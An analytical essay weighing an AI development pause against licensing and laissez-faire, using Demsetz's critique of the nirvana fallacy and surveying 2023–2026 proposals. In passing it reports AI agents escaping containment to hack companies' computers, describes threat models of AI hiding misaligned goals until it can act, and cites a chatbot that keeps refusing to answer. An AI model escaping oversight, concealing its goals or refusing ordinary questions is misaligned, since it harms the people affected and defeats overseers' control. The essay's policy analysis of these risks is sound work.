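# Judging an AI development pause against realistic alternatives

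## Comparing real institutions with real institutions

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Governments worried about where this work is heading have roughly three options. They can halt it for a while (a pause), require developers to get official approval (licensing), or leave it to the firms, with the courts and the firms' own promises as the check (laissez-faire). In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause, but none followed, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down.

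Supporters and opponents of a pause often make the same unfair comparison, between a real institution and an imaginary one. A supporter compares today's race, with its hurried releases and rivals who each fear falling behind, with a pause that every country obeys and that ends on the day researchers solve the safety problems. An opponent compares a slow, ill-informed regulator with a market in which customers spot dangerous products and courts make the manufacturers pay. The imaginary institution will always look better, so neither comparison shows which policy to choose.

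### The regimes and what they act on

A pause is a binding halt to building more capable frontier models, either for a stated period or until stated conditions hold. Licensing requires a developer to get official approval before it trains or releases a frontier model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists licensing, mandatory evaluations and incident reporting among the hurdles to further scaling that lawmakers are imposing or considering. Unlike licensing, a duty to test or report leaves the firm to decide whether to go ahead. Under laissez-faire, firms develop frontier models subject only to general law, such as liability for damage, and to voluntary commitments.

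These options overlap. A licensing office that rejected every application would be imposing a pause, and someone would have to run a similar office to grant exemptions from a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centres. In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht treats this moratorium as one version of a pause, though training could continue in existing data centres.

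Pacing, unlike a pause, means slowing capability gains without stopping them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants to pace the frontier and considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He would pause first, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as the rivalry with China allowed.

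Any of these rules has to act on something that developers need. A frontier model needs compute (chips and the data centres that house them), methods, and staff who know how to combine the two. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations it takes. Better methods reach the same capability with less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, an essay against pausing, wolajacy (2026) names two basic forces behind AI, the long-run improvement of chips and the growth of investment. Governments can control some of these inputs more easily than others. Advanced AI chips are specialised goods, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* points out, while the energy supply serves every purpose at once. Methods are harder to control than either, because an engineer who changes jobs can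 take a training technique along. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that using a piece of information in production tends to reveal it, and that people who change jobs carry it from firm to firm.

### Demsetz against Arrow

The dispute about method also begins with Arrow's paper. Arrow concluded that a competitive economy puts too little effort into invention. Invention is risky, and investors are reluctant to take risks they cannot pass on. Inventors capture only part of the value they create, because others copy them. Information costs almost nothing to share once it exists, so any price on it shuts out people who could have used it. Arrow wrote that the best allocation would require the government, or some other body not governed by profit and loss, to finance research.

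Harold Demsetz, then at the University of Chicago, replied in *Information and Efficiency* (1969). He accepted that the market falls short of the ideal but denied that this makes it inefficient. He thought Arrow had followed what he called the nirvana approach, which means comparing an existing arrangement with an ideal norm, finding a gap, and concluding that the arrangement is bad. Demsetz wanted economists to ask which of the available real arrangements copes best with the problem. Scholars now call this comparative institutional analysis. It still uses the ideal as a yardstick for measuring every candidate. Hester Peirce, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), illustrated the error in a 2019 speech, *Alligators in Nirvana*, with the economist George Stigler's story of an opera contest between two singers. The judge hears the first make some mistakes and immediately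 gives the prize to the second, whom he has not heard.

Demsetz thought the nirvana approach especially prone to three fallacies, and he found all of them in Arrow.

Concluding that the government should pay for invention because the market underinvests in it is the fallacy that the grass is always greener. One has to study public finance to know whether it would do better. This criticism is a little hard on Arrow, whose closing pages do ask how a government would decide how much to spend and get value for the money. He also cites a colleague, C. J. Hitch, who thought governments tend to avoid risky projects and centralise too much. Demsetz had noticed those pages but, according to the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), complained that they never led Arrow to reconsider his charge that the market is inefficient.

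People in the pause debate make the same inference when they go from "companies are racing" to "a moratorium would be safer". The dangers of the race are a good reason to examine a moratorium like the one in the data-centre bill, but they don't show where the builders would go next. *From AGI to ASI* warns that uneven rules may push development into jurisdictions with weaker oversight. If enough of it moved, the same race would continue under poorer supervision. Perhaps very little would move, but finding out requires examining the moratorium's likely effects as well as the dangers of the race.

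The free lunch fallacy is to count the benefit of an improvement but not its cost. Arrow had imagined markets in "commodity-options", contracts under which a buyer pays now and receives, say, a load of wheat only if the rains fail. If such a market existed for every contingency, anyone could sell off any risk, and fear of risk would no longer hold back good projects. Real economies lack most of these markets, and Arrow counted that against them. Demsetz asked what the markets would cost. Suppose trading in drought contracts cost $5 million a year to run and was worth $3 million a year to farmers. Then the lack of such a market is not a defect, and a government that set one up would make people $2 million a year poorer. Demsetz only supposed that the costs exceeded the gains. The Fraser Institute, a think tank that favours markets, goes too far when it calls the missing contracts a market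 success, because nobody can know that without figures for both the costs and the gains.

Critics of a pause make the same point about enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that when Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training at a panel in November 2026, the technology founder Max Hodak replied that a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Nora Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire*, goes further, arguing that the global machinery needed for enforcement would raise the risk of a permanent worldwide tyranny. Whether enforcement would be that harmful is a disputed factual question, but it would certainly have some drawbacks, and a case for a pause has to weigh them against the benefits. Laissez-faire spares firms the permits and inspections, but if a model then causes a disaster, people who never bought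 it will be harmed.

The last fallacy is that people could be different. Arrow had noted that insurers never cover everything, because a shopkeeper with full fire insurance takes less care with the stove. Demsetz agreed, but he treated this carelessness, which economists call moral hazard, as a cost of providing insurance, like the cost of digging up iron ore. Mining companies leave some ore in the ground because it is too expensive to dig up, and nobody thinks that makes mining inefficient. Insurance would be complete if people were different, but they aren't. The same reasoning applies to officials. Demsetz thought a better postal service was technically possible and economically promising, but politicians avoided improvements that might eliminate postal workers' jobs and lead voters to remove the politicians from office.

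A proposal for a pause makes this mistake when it needs governments to trust one another more than they do. In September 2026 several heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, and China dismissed the call as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the race could prove harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. A plan that depends on Beijing taking American companies at their word therefore assumes a Chinese government unlike the real one. Lifland's proposal is more realistic in this respect because it includes a plan for what to do if the talks fail. Supporters of voluntary commitments make the same mistake if they assume that companies can easily restrain themselves. *Pacing the Frontier* describes every company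 as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

Demsetz thought there was a sound case for abolishing a legal monopoly, because a government can do it and because the competition that replaces it behaves fairly predictably. He saw a weaker case for handing risk and moral hazard over to public bodies, because the hazards would remain and nobody could yet predict how those bodies would behave. An arrangement better than the market might well exist, he wrote, "but Arrow has not demonstrated it" (quoted in the blog post *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions*, 2015). These tests are hard for everyone in the AI debate to meet. No government has run a pause on frontier AI, so it is hard to predict how one would work. But a market in systems that may soon automate AI research is also new, and the record of the ordinary software market is weak evidence of how it would behave.

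### How markets fail and how governments fail

Economists in Demsetz's day had a well-developed theory of why markets fail but no comparable theory of why governments fail. Charles Wolf of the RAND Corporation tried to provide one in *A Theory of "Non-Market Failure"* (1978).

A market failure occurs when private incentives produce a worse result than is attainable. Textbooks usually measure the failure against a theoretical optimum instead, which leads to the nirvana fallacy. Wolf lists four sources of market failure. Some costs or benefits, called externalities, fall on outsiders. Some goods are cheapest when a single firm makes them all, which gives that firm a monopoly. Buyers and sellers may lack information or the freedom to move. Markets may also distribute income unfairly, though most economists would keep this separate from the other three.

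For AI risk the externality is the important one, and Wolf gives the condition in a line. In simplified notation, output is at its efficient level when

mc = v + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ)

where mc is the cost of producing one more unit, v is what the buyer will pay for it, and each e is its value to one of the k other people whom it affects. A seller looks only at mc and v. If the outsiders suffer harm, the e terms are negative, and the seller keeps producing after the total has fallen below the cost. Some invented figures make this concrete. A training run costs $1 billion, earns $3 billion, and carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe for everybody else. The expected harm is $10 billion. The firm sees a gain of $2 billion where society as a whole, the firm included, faces an expected loss of $8 billion.

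A government failure occurs when poor information, bad incentives or abuse lead public action to produce a worse result than was attainable. Wolf traced such failures to the unusual position of public agencies. Their output is hard to define and harder to measure. Usually only one agency does a given job, so nobody can compare it with a rival. It has no profit-and-loss line, and no reliable mechanism shuts it down if it performs badly. Politicians are often rewarded for publicising a problem and proposing a remedy, while others have to make the remedy work, frequently over a longer period than politicians care about.

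An agency without a bottom line has to invent its own standards of good work, and these can drift away from its purpose. Wolf called such standards "internalities", by analogy with externalities, because they bring an agency's private costs and benefits into decisions that should be based on society's. In 1972, for example, the US Chief of Naval Operations warned his commanders against spending too little. The year's spending target had risen by more than $400 million, and a shortfall might cost the Navy part of the next year's budget. The postal system paid its postmasters according to how many employees, branch offices or trucks they had. The other problems Wolf names are redundant and rising costs, new side effects created by the remedy itself, and distributional inequity. An AI licensing office could develop internalities too. It might judge itself by the number of licences it issues,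 or it might fear only approvals that later go wrong and so refuse far too many applications.

Wolf wrote that, in general, either market failure or government failure could be the larger, so a market failure is necessary but not sufficient to justify intervention. He also saw that the evidence is lopsided, because an analyst has to compare market failures that have already happened with government failures that might happen. The evidence on AI has a further problem, because a pause is untried and the worst of the harms that would justify it have not happened either.

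Neil Komesar, a legal scholar, came to the same choice by asking who takes part in each institution. He argued in *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994) that a society that agrees on its goals must still decide whether the market, the political process or the courts should pursue them. Each responds to the people who take part, and taking part requires money, time and knowledge. Daniel Cole, in *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (2013), retells an example from Komesar's later work. The law professor Richard Epstein wanted courts to compensate far more landowners for losses caused by regulation. Komesar argued that judges could hear only a small fraction of these claims unless the judiciary grew so much that its character changed, so most owners might be better off with the faulty legislature they already had.

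Komesar also noticed that institutions tend to fail together, for the same reasons. This could happen with AI. A handful of companies have an enormous stake in frontier development and can afford both lawyers and lobbyists, while the possible harm is spread over billions of people. Many of those people have no say in the market because they are not customers. They have little influence in politics because each of them has little reason to organise. They reach the courts late because courts generally act only after an injury. Moving the decision from one institution to another does not by itself give them more influence. Reformers who overlook this set off what Cole calls a cycling problem, in which market failures prompt government solutions, the solutions fail, and people call for markets again.

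### Nirvana in AI policy, and in Demsetz

Jiawei Zhang, a legal researcher at Berkeley and Munich, applied the three fallacies to AI in *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025). Zhang attributes the greener-grass fallacy to two groups. One demands human oversight of algorithms after listing the faults of machines but not those of humans. The other wants licensing, audits or regulatory sandboxes (schemes in which firms try out products under official supervision) without explaining why officials, who are short of technical expertise and slow to react, would do better than the companies, whose self-regulation Zhang thinks sometimes works. Zhang's example of the free-lunch fallacy is a provision of China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI. Zhang reads it as a zero-risk standard that leaves users with a chatbot that keeps apologising and declining to answer. Zhang finds the fallacy that people could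 be different in proposals for a legal duty of truthfulness on language models, which learned their carelessness from human writing, and in demands that machines explain their decisions more fully than any human can.

Zhang says that the essay challenges only the reasoning behind proposals, not any specific proposal. That is the right way to read it, because licensing could be a good idea even if an argument for it is bad. Still, most of the examples are regulations or calls for regulation. One apparent exception is Google's Gemini chatbot, which generated pictures of a female pope and a black George Washington after Google had trained it to be more inclusive. Zhang uses it to warn against excessive human intervention, but the people who intervened worked for a private company, so it is at least as good a warning about self-regulation. Zhang also wants policymakers to compare AI's risks with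 those that people already live with, such as bias and misinformation. That seems fair for chatbots, but it helps much less with risks that have no everyday counterpart. One such risk is the fear in *Pacing the Frontier* that capabilities will outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.

According to Cole, Demsetz had himself taken the nirvana approach in an article published in 1967, two years before his attack on Arrow. The article used the history of an indigenous people in Canada who hunted animals for their fur to explain why societies move from common to private property. Demsetz emphasized the difficulty of turning an open commons into a regulated one, assuming that every member of the tribe had to agree and that a single holdout could therefore block the change. He concluded that private property was better without estimating how hard it would be to turn the same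 commons into private holdings. Cole writes that the article "exemplifies perfectly" the nirvana approach, while allowing that its claims for private ownership may be correct. Demsetz had examined the failings of only the institution he liked less. Since even he did this, the rule against it has to apply to every side, including those who quote him.

### The same questions for every regime

Belrose starts from the premise that societies do not pause most new technologies, so the burden of proof lies on whoever wants to pause this one. As a default in politics that may be reasonable. In a comparison it gives laissez-faire a head start, just as a demand that developers first prove their models safe gives a head start to a pause. A symmetric rule does without either presumption and puts the same five questions to a pause, to licensing and to laissez-faire:

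- Who decides? Somebody always does. Under laissez-faire it is executives and investors, with judges arriving afterwards.
- What do they know? A developer knows its own model best and may have reasons to keep quiet about it. An official has to get the information from the developer or find it out independently.
- What do they gain? Profit is the obvious answer for firms. Budgets, votes and the avoidance of blame are the answers that Wolf and Demsetz would look for in governments.
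- Who evades? Restricted work can carry on in places, firms or forms that the restriction does not reach, which is known as leakage. A company that can dodge a licence may also be able to dodge a lawsuit, or go bankrupt before it has to pay.
- How do errors get corrected? Firms that sell bad products lose money, usually. Agencies have no such test, and a legislature may take years to admit a mistake.

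The last question is harder for AI than for most industries, because errors in both directions may be difficult to undo. Refunds and court awards cannot reverse a catastrophe. But wolajacy argues that a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a collapse of investment that would be difficult to reverse. If that is right, a government that paused by mistake could not simply lift the ban and have developers resume where they stopped.

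## The case for a pause

People who want a pause think that failing to pause when it is necessary would be far worse than pausing by mistake. A country could lose its whole population if its government failed to pause, whereas a mistaken pause would lose it years of progress and perhaps a great deal of investment. Their argument has four premises: more capable AI carries a serious chance of an irreversible catastrophe; researchers need time to learn how to make it safe; competing companies will not give them that time; and governments can still impose a halt but may lose the means to do so.

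### Why stop, and why now

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025) base the first premise on how developers make AI models. An automated process adjusts billions of numbers until a model performs well, and nobody can read the model's goals from those numbers or set the goals by hand. A superintelligence, meaning an AI much smarter than people at every mental task, might therefore pursue goals that nobody chose, and people might be unable to stop it. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Because these are opinions about an unprecedented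 event, they show that informed people share the worry but can't establish the actual probability.

Advocates gained more concrete evidence in 2026. Senator Sanders's *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026) describes a test in which more than 1,000 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet got online, exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and broke into another company's computers and then into OpenAI's own. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to his office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The incident is good evidence that a leading company can lose track of its own systems, but much weaker evidence that such systems could overpower a society that was fighting back.

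Alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, needs time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) why he expects it to take years. Engineers usually improve a product by watching it fail, but a capable AI system with the wrong goals might behave well until it no longer needed to, when it would be too late to fix. Developers may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and redo their training runs. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could finish in a decade. He thinks a few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster than people. Scher and colleagues would not rely on this approach, because it needs AI that is already aligned, or at least safely contained, to work out how to align AI.

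AI company leaders say they would pause voluntarily if everyone else did. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. But competition, profit and a White House anxious about China's progress stand in the way.

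Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, uses a simple model of two rival countries to show why an assurance that the other side will also hold back might matter so much. If your country rushes and builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and if humanity survives, your country shapes the world that follows. If the rival gets there first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and the rival shapes any world that survives. If both hold back, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, and the surviving world is somewhere between the two. We can add invented values to the model: 1 for a world your country shapes, 0.4 for one the rival shapes, 0.7 for the mixed world, and 0 for extinction.

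- When the rival rushes, rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to you and holding back is worth 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.
- When the rival holds back, rushing is still worth 0.5, but holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

In Carlsmith's version, which game theorists call a stag hunt, your best move is to do whatever the rival does. In a prisoner's dilemma, you would gain by rushing whether or not the rival did. The stag hunt is more hopeful because an agreement to hold back gives neither side a reason to break it. But this depends on the players believing the danger is real, since a government that thinks it is imaginary will rush whatever the others do.

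Inspectors can help enforce a pause by looking for the thousands of expensive, specialised chips that frontier training needs. Scher and colleagues worry that this advantage is shrinking. By the estimate they use, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year, so after four years a developer would need only about an eightieth as much. Governments may also start to build secret facilities. And once somebody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors have to police the use of models as well as their training.

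Someone who accepts all this could still start building the means to stop and decide later whether to use them. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes" and thinks the case for it is quite strong. Scher and colleagues want to halt now, because nobody can predict which training run will produce dangerous capabilities, and a government that waits for proof may act too late.

### Carlsmith's challenge to opponents

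Carlsmith sets aside opponents of restraint who deny that AI could realistically kill or disempower humanity, and challenges those who admit that it could. He writes that their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in the cases where humanity survives only by slowing down.

An opponent can reply that restraint would fail in those cases, or that it would do more harm in all the others, for example by concentrating power in one government. Carlsmith concedes that such harms could be reason enough to reject a particular scheme. So his challenge works against anyone who wants no way of stopping at all, but it doesn't settle what that way should be. Carlsmith doubts that a single long pause is the best model. He would require developers to meet a safety standard at each new level of capability. He thinks it reasonable for a country to make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certifies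 that the developer has met the standard, which amounts to a licence requirement.

### The proposals

Calls for a pause differ so much that an objection to one may not touch another.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who must obey | What stays allowed | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | The labs, or governments if the labs refuse | All AI labs | Models no more powerful than GPT-4 | The passing of at least six months |
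| Statement, October 2025 | Nobody named | Every developer | Anything short of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty, November 2025 | A council led by the US and China | All countries, under pressure if necessary | Existing models, narrow AI, small training runs | A judgement that the danger has passed |
| Plan A, July 2026 | The US and China, each regulating its own firms | Every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain | Training under a shared ceiling, up to the level of top human experts | Confidence in alignment, reached in 2040 in the scenario |
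| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Congress, then a new federal department | Developers in the US | Less advanced AI | The department's safety rules; the ban on superintelligence is permanent |
| Hendrycks's pause, November 2026 | Presumably the US government | Labs with the biggest training runs | Narrow models, sales of existing ones | No set date |

The 2023 letter asked for the least. Its signatories wanted labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months", and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Even if the labs had complied, six months would have been very short by the argument above, since Kokotajlo thinks a few months are probably not enough.

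Tens of thousands of people signed the statement of October 2025, which would prohibit superintelligence not for a fixed period but until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. This prohibition is hard to enforce because it bans a result, superintelligence, while an inspector has to decide whether to allow a training run before it begins, when nobody knows how capable the model will be. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) calls on governments to enact the same kind of prohibition now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

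Scher and colleagues turn the ban into rules that an inspector could apply. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and have to accept monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not for smaller runs. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would forbid anyone to repeat that run.

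The draft treaty would also require any cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100s, or their equivalent, to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, they would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so a small hidden cluster could do little harm unless methods improved. Because methods do improve, the treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would undermine inspection. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Inspectors would interview them and rely on whistleblowers.

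The halt could last for decades. The draft does not set an exact condition for ending it, but suggests a years-long record of solved alignment problems, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious, globally monitored project to continue the work. It openly acknowledges that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments would gain powers they could abuse.

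AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, better known as Plan A, instead describes a scenario in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, an unofficial digest, they begin by halting all new training while each country declares its chips. Training resumes after long negotiations. Companies publish their methods, and the two governments raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate. In 2035 they stop when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and set those systems to work on alignment. They restart in 2040, though the plan allows the pause to go on indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Apart from the opening halt, the plan pauses development for five of its eleven years and limits the pace for the rest.

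Plan A and the treaty involve incompatible uses of the time, because Plan A relies on training that the treaty would prohibit. The AI Futures Project calls a complete stop "Plan S" and thinks even a well-run version could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, leaving the world in another race with little gained from the delay. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, cites an example from arms control, the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. The choice depends on how long a deal between Washington and Beijing would hold, and on whether people can safely get useful work out of expert-level AI that they don't yet fully trust. Someone pessimistic about getting that work safely should prefer the treaty even if it might not last.

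Plan A also provides for the agreement's failure. Chips that accumulate during the agreement would speed up any race that followed it. So China would build its new data centres in Canada, and America would build its own in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, each would have to destroy its machines or see the rival seize them.

The autumn proposals are mostly American and domestic. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. After that, firms would submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The pause is therefore a temporary step toward licensing. People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison.

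The permanent ban on superintelligence may cover more systems than its name suggests. The bill's summary defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the same panel where Dan Hendrycks called for a pause, Max Hodak said that today's models already amount to artificial general intelligence (AI at about the human level). If a court agreed with him, the ban might cover products already on sale. Representative Greg Casar, the bill's co-sponsor, says that it would not pause all AI, so the definition probably needs revision.

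Hendrycks wants an indefinite pause on only the largest training runs. Constantin reports that Hendrycks would exempt narrow systems, such as voice models and DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold, and let labs keep selling access to their existing models. During the pause, labs could make those models more reliable and help patch critical infrastructure. Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules, but says he changed his mind after companies blocked them for years.

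### What exists and what someone would have to build

Governments already have some of what these plans need. A few firms design and make nearly all advanced chips. The United States controls exports of sensitive technology, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Any national government can make a type of training run illegal on its own territory.

The international parts of a pause do not exist yet. Someone would have to set up the council, recruit inspectors whom both powers trust, find the chips companies have already bought, and write the rules on research. Alexander thinks the devices for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready, and Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost under $10 billion. There is also no agreed test for when alignment is good enough. Scher and colleagues add that the political will is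 missing too, and propose building up to the treaty in stages.

A domestic pause like Hendrycks's would be the easiest to set up, perhaps requiring only a statute and a workable definition, but it might also achieve the least. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Kokotajlo is more hopeful because he thinks Chinese progress builds largely on American progress, so a slowdown in the United States would slow China too. He now wants the United States to regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. The disagreement matters because a domestic pause is the only kind that a single legislature could pass.

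### Compared with what?

Advocates reply that critics who list these gaps are comparing a flawed pause with an idealized race, in which careful firms win and then share the benefits. Critics fear that China would run a covert project, but covert projects inside frontier companies are roughly what the world has now, according to the unofficial digest of Plan A. Critics also fear that a pause would give officials too much power. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology. Alexander asks opponents what they expect governments to do when a crisis comes, and whether that would serve them better than Plan A.

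This is a fair use of Demsetz's question against the other side. It is also a problem for Plan A. Alexander explains that in the scenario America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it really would. The plan therefore depends on an ideal institution, an American government that stays wise for a decade, and comparing it with the actual race repeats the mistake Demsetz described. The AI Futures Project does present the plan as a recommendation, and puts the chance that anything like it happens at only 5–20%.

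Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A, and thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. Those estimates make the choice look easy. Someone who puts the danger of the race at 10% can't compare that figure directly with his 15%, because they would presumably also put the risk under Plan A below 15%. Both need to estimate how much the plan would reduce the risk, taking into account the risk if it breaks down halfway.

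Scher and colleagues sometimes skip the comparison and argue that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. But if every available policy carries some risk, the sensible choice is the one with the lowest risk, and we can't tell whether that is the halt without estimating the halt's own risk. Even if a halt is better than a race, it may not be better than licensing, which could also stop a dangerous training run.

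### Who supports a pause

Most Americans want slower progress. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, Associated Press, 2026) describes a poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

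It is less clear whether Americans want a pause. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) cited 64–69% support for one in the United States. But in September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported as its headline finding that Americans want to slow development, not stop it. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies, a policy closer to licensing. People who say AI is moving too fast could accept any of these policies, so the polls are better evidence against laissez-faire than for a pause.

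Opinion inside the industry is similar. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, but Amodei had proposed pacing that day rather than a pause. Some employees go further. Researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the Sanders–Casar bill, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), which describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump has told the United Nations that he opposes any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Hendrycks thinks politicians can now discuss a pause openly in Washington because the November midterm elections showed them how strongly voters feel.

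## The case for licensing and how licensing works in practice

A licensing law makes the developer show that a frontier model is safe enough before training or releasing it. For most products, officials who want to stop a sale have to show that the product is dangerous. Drugs and airliners are exceptions because a bad one can kill many people before anyone collects evidence of the danger. An AI developer also knows its own model best, so it can produce evidence about the model's safety far more easily than an official could.

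If most new models turn out to be harmless, licensing is less disruptive than a pause, because a pause holds back all of them while a licensing office delays the safe ones only for as long as its review takes. The office can also raise its standard as models become more dangerous, and it could stop all approvals in an emergency. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares current models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs. He thinks models may soon be more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, which might require stricter rules than he proposes.

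Amodei came to this view late. In 2023 and 2024, nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so he expected early legislation to create pointless paperwork and miss the real risks. Anthropic supported disclosure laws instead. The hacking abilities of its Mythos Preview model then convinced him that the risks had arrived.

How good the tests have to be depends on the alternative. Take the invented training run from earlier, with its $2 billion profit and its $10 billion of expected harm from a catastrophe. Suppose that a licence review costs another $500 million in delay and paperwork, and that the examiners catch a share d of dangerous models and never reject a safe one. In billions of dollars, the licensed run is worth about

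2 − 0.5 − 10 × (1 − d)

Without a licence the run is worth −8, and a ban is worth 0. So licensing beats laissez-faire if the examiners catch more than 5% of dangerous models, but it beats a ban only if they catch more than 85%. If the catastrophe is ten times less likely, licensing beats a ban however bad the examiners are, but it beats laissez-faire only if they catch more than half. Someone who thinks the danger is large should prefer licensing to a pause only if they trust the tests a lot.

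### One approval from start to finish

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a company needs official clearance to develop or sell a product. (Scher also worked on the draft treaty to halt AI development.) The paper's version is based on the US regulators of aircraft, drugs and nuclear power. It could require clearance for training a model, publishing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or offering access to a model that stays on the company's servers.

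A company planning a very large training run would first notify the regulator. Drug companies similarly file their plans with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a drug on people, and may start 30 days later unless the agency objects. Early notice matters even more for AI. An untested drug harms nobody while it is stored in a laboratory, but an AI system can do harm during a test, as the OpenAI agents did when they broke into another company's computers.

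The company then submits a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model will not cause unacceptable harm. Mark and Scher want this submitted before development starts. Nobody knows then what the model will be able to do, so the argument has to be about precautions, such as how the company will protect the weights and which test results would make it stop. Nuclear regulation is a precedent, since it requires reactor builders to include features that prevent accidents. Mark and Scher suggest that the AI equivalents are keeping a model off the internet and preventing its weights from leaking.

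Outsiders test the model once it exists. Under Amodei's June proposal, they would test for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other risks arrive sooner. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Private organisations can pay better salaries, but they may be too lenient if developers choose their own testers.

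Next the regulator approves the model, rejects it or asks for more evidence. It needs a deadline, and the law has to specify what happens if the regulator misses it. When the regulator is overworked, automatic approval lets dangerous models through, while automatic refusal imposes a pause that nobody decided on.

An approval usually comes with conditions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's design, then separately certifies the factory that will make copies of it. Copies of an AI model are identical, so a licensing system for AI has little need of a factory certificate. But developers keep modifying their models, and customers connect them to new tools, so the licence has to define which changes need a new approval.

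Finally, the regulator can withdraw its approval. The FDA keeps monitoring drugs after they go on sale, and Amodei wants the government to be able to reverse a model's release as well as block it. Withdrawing approval works while the model runs only on its developer's servers, but not once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. The regulator should therefore apply its strictest test to publishing weights.

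### What American law permits

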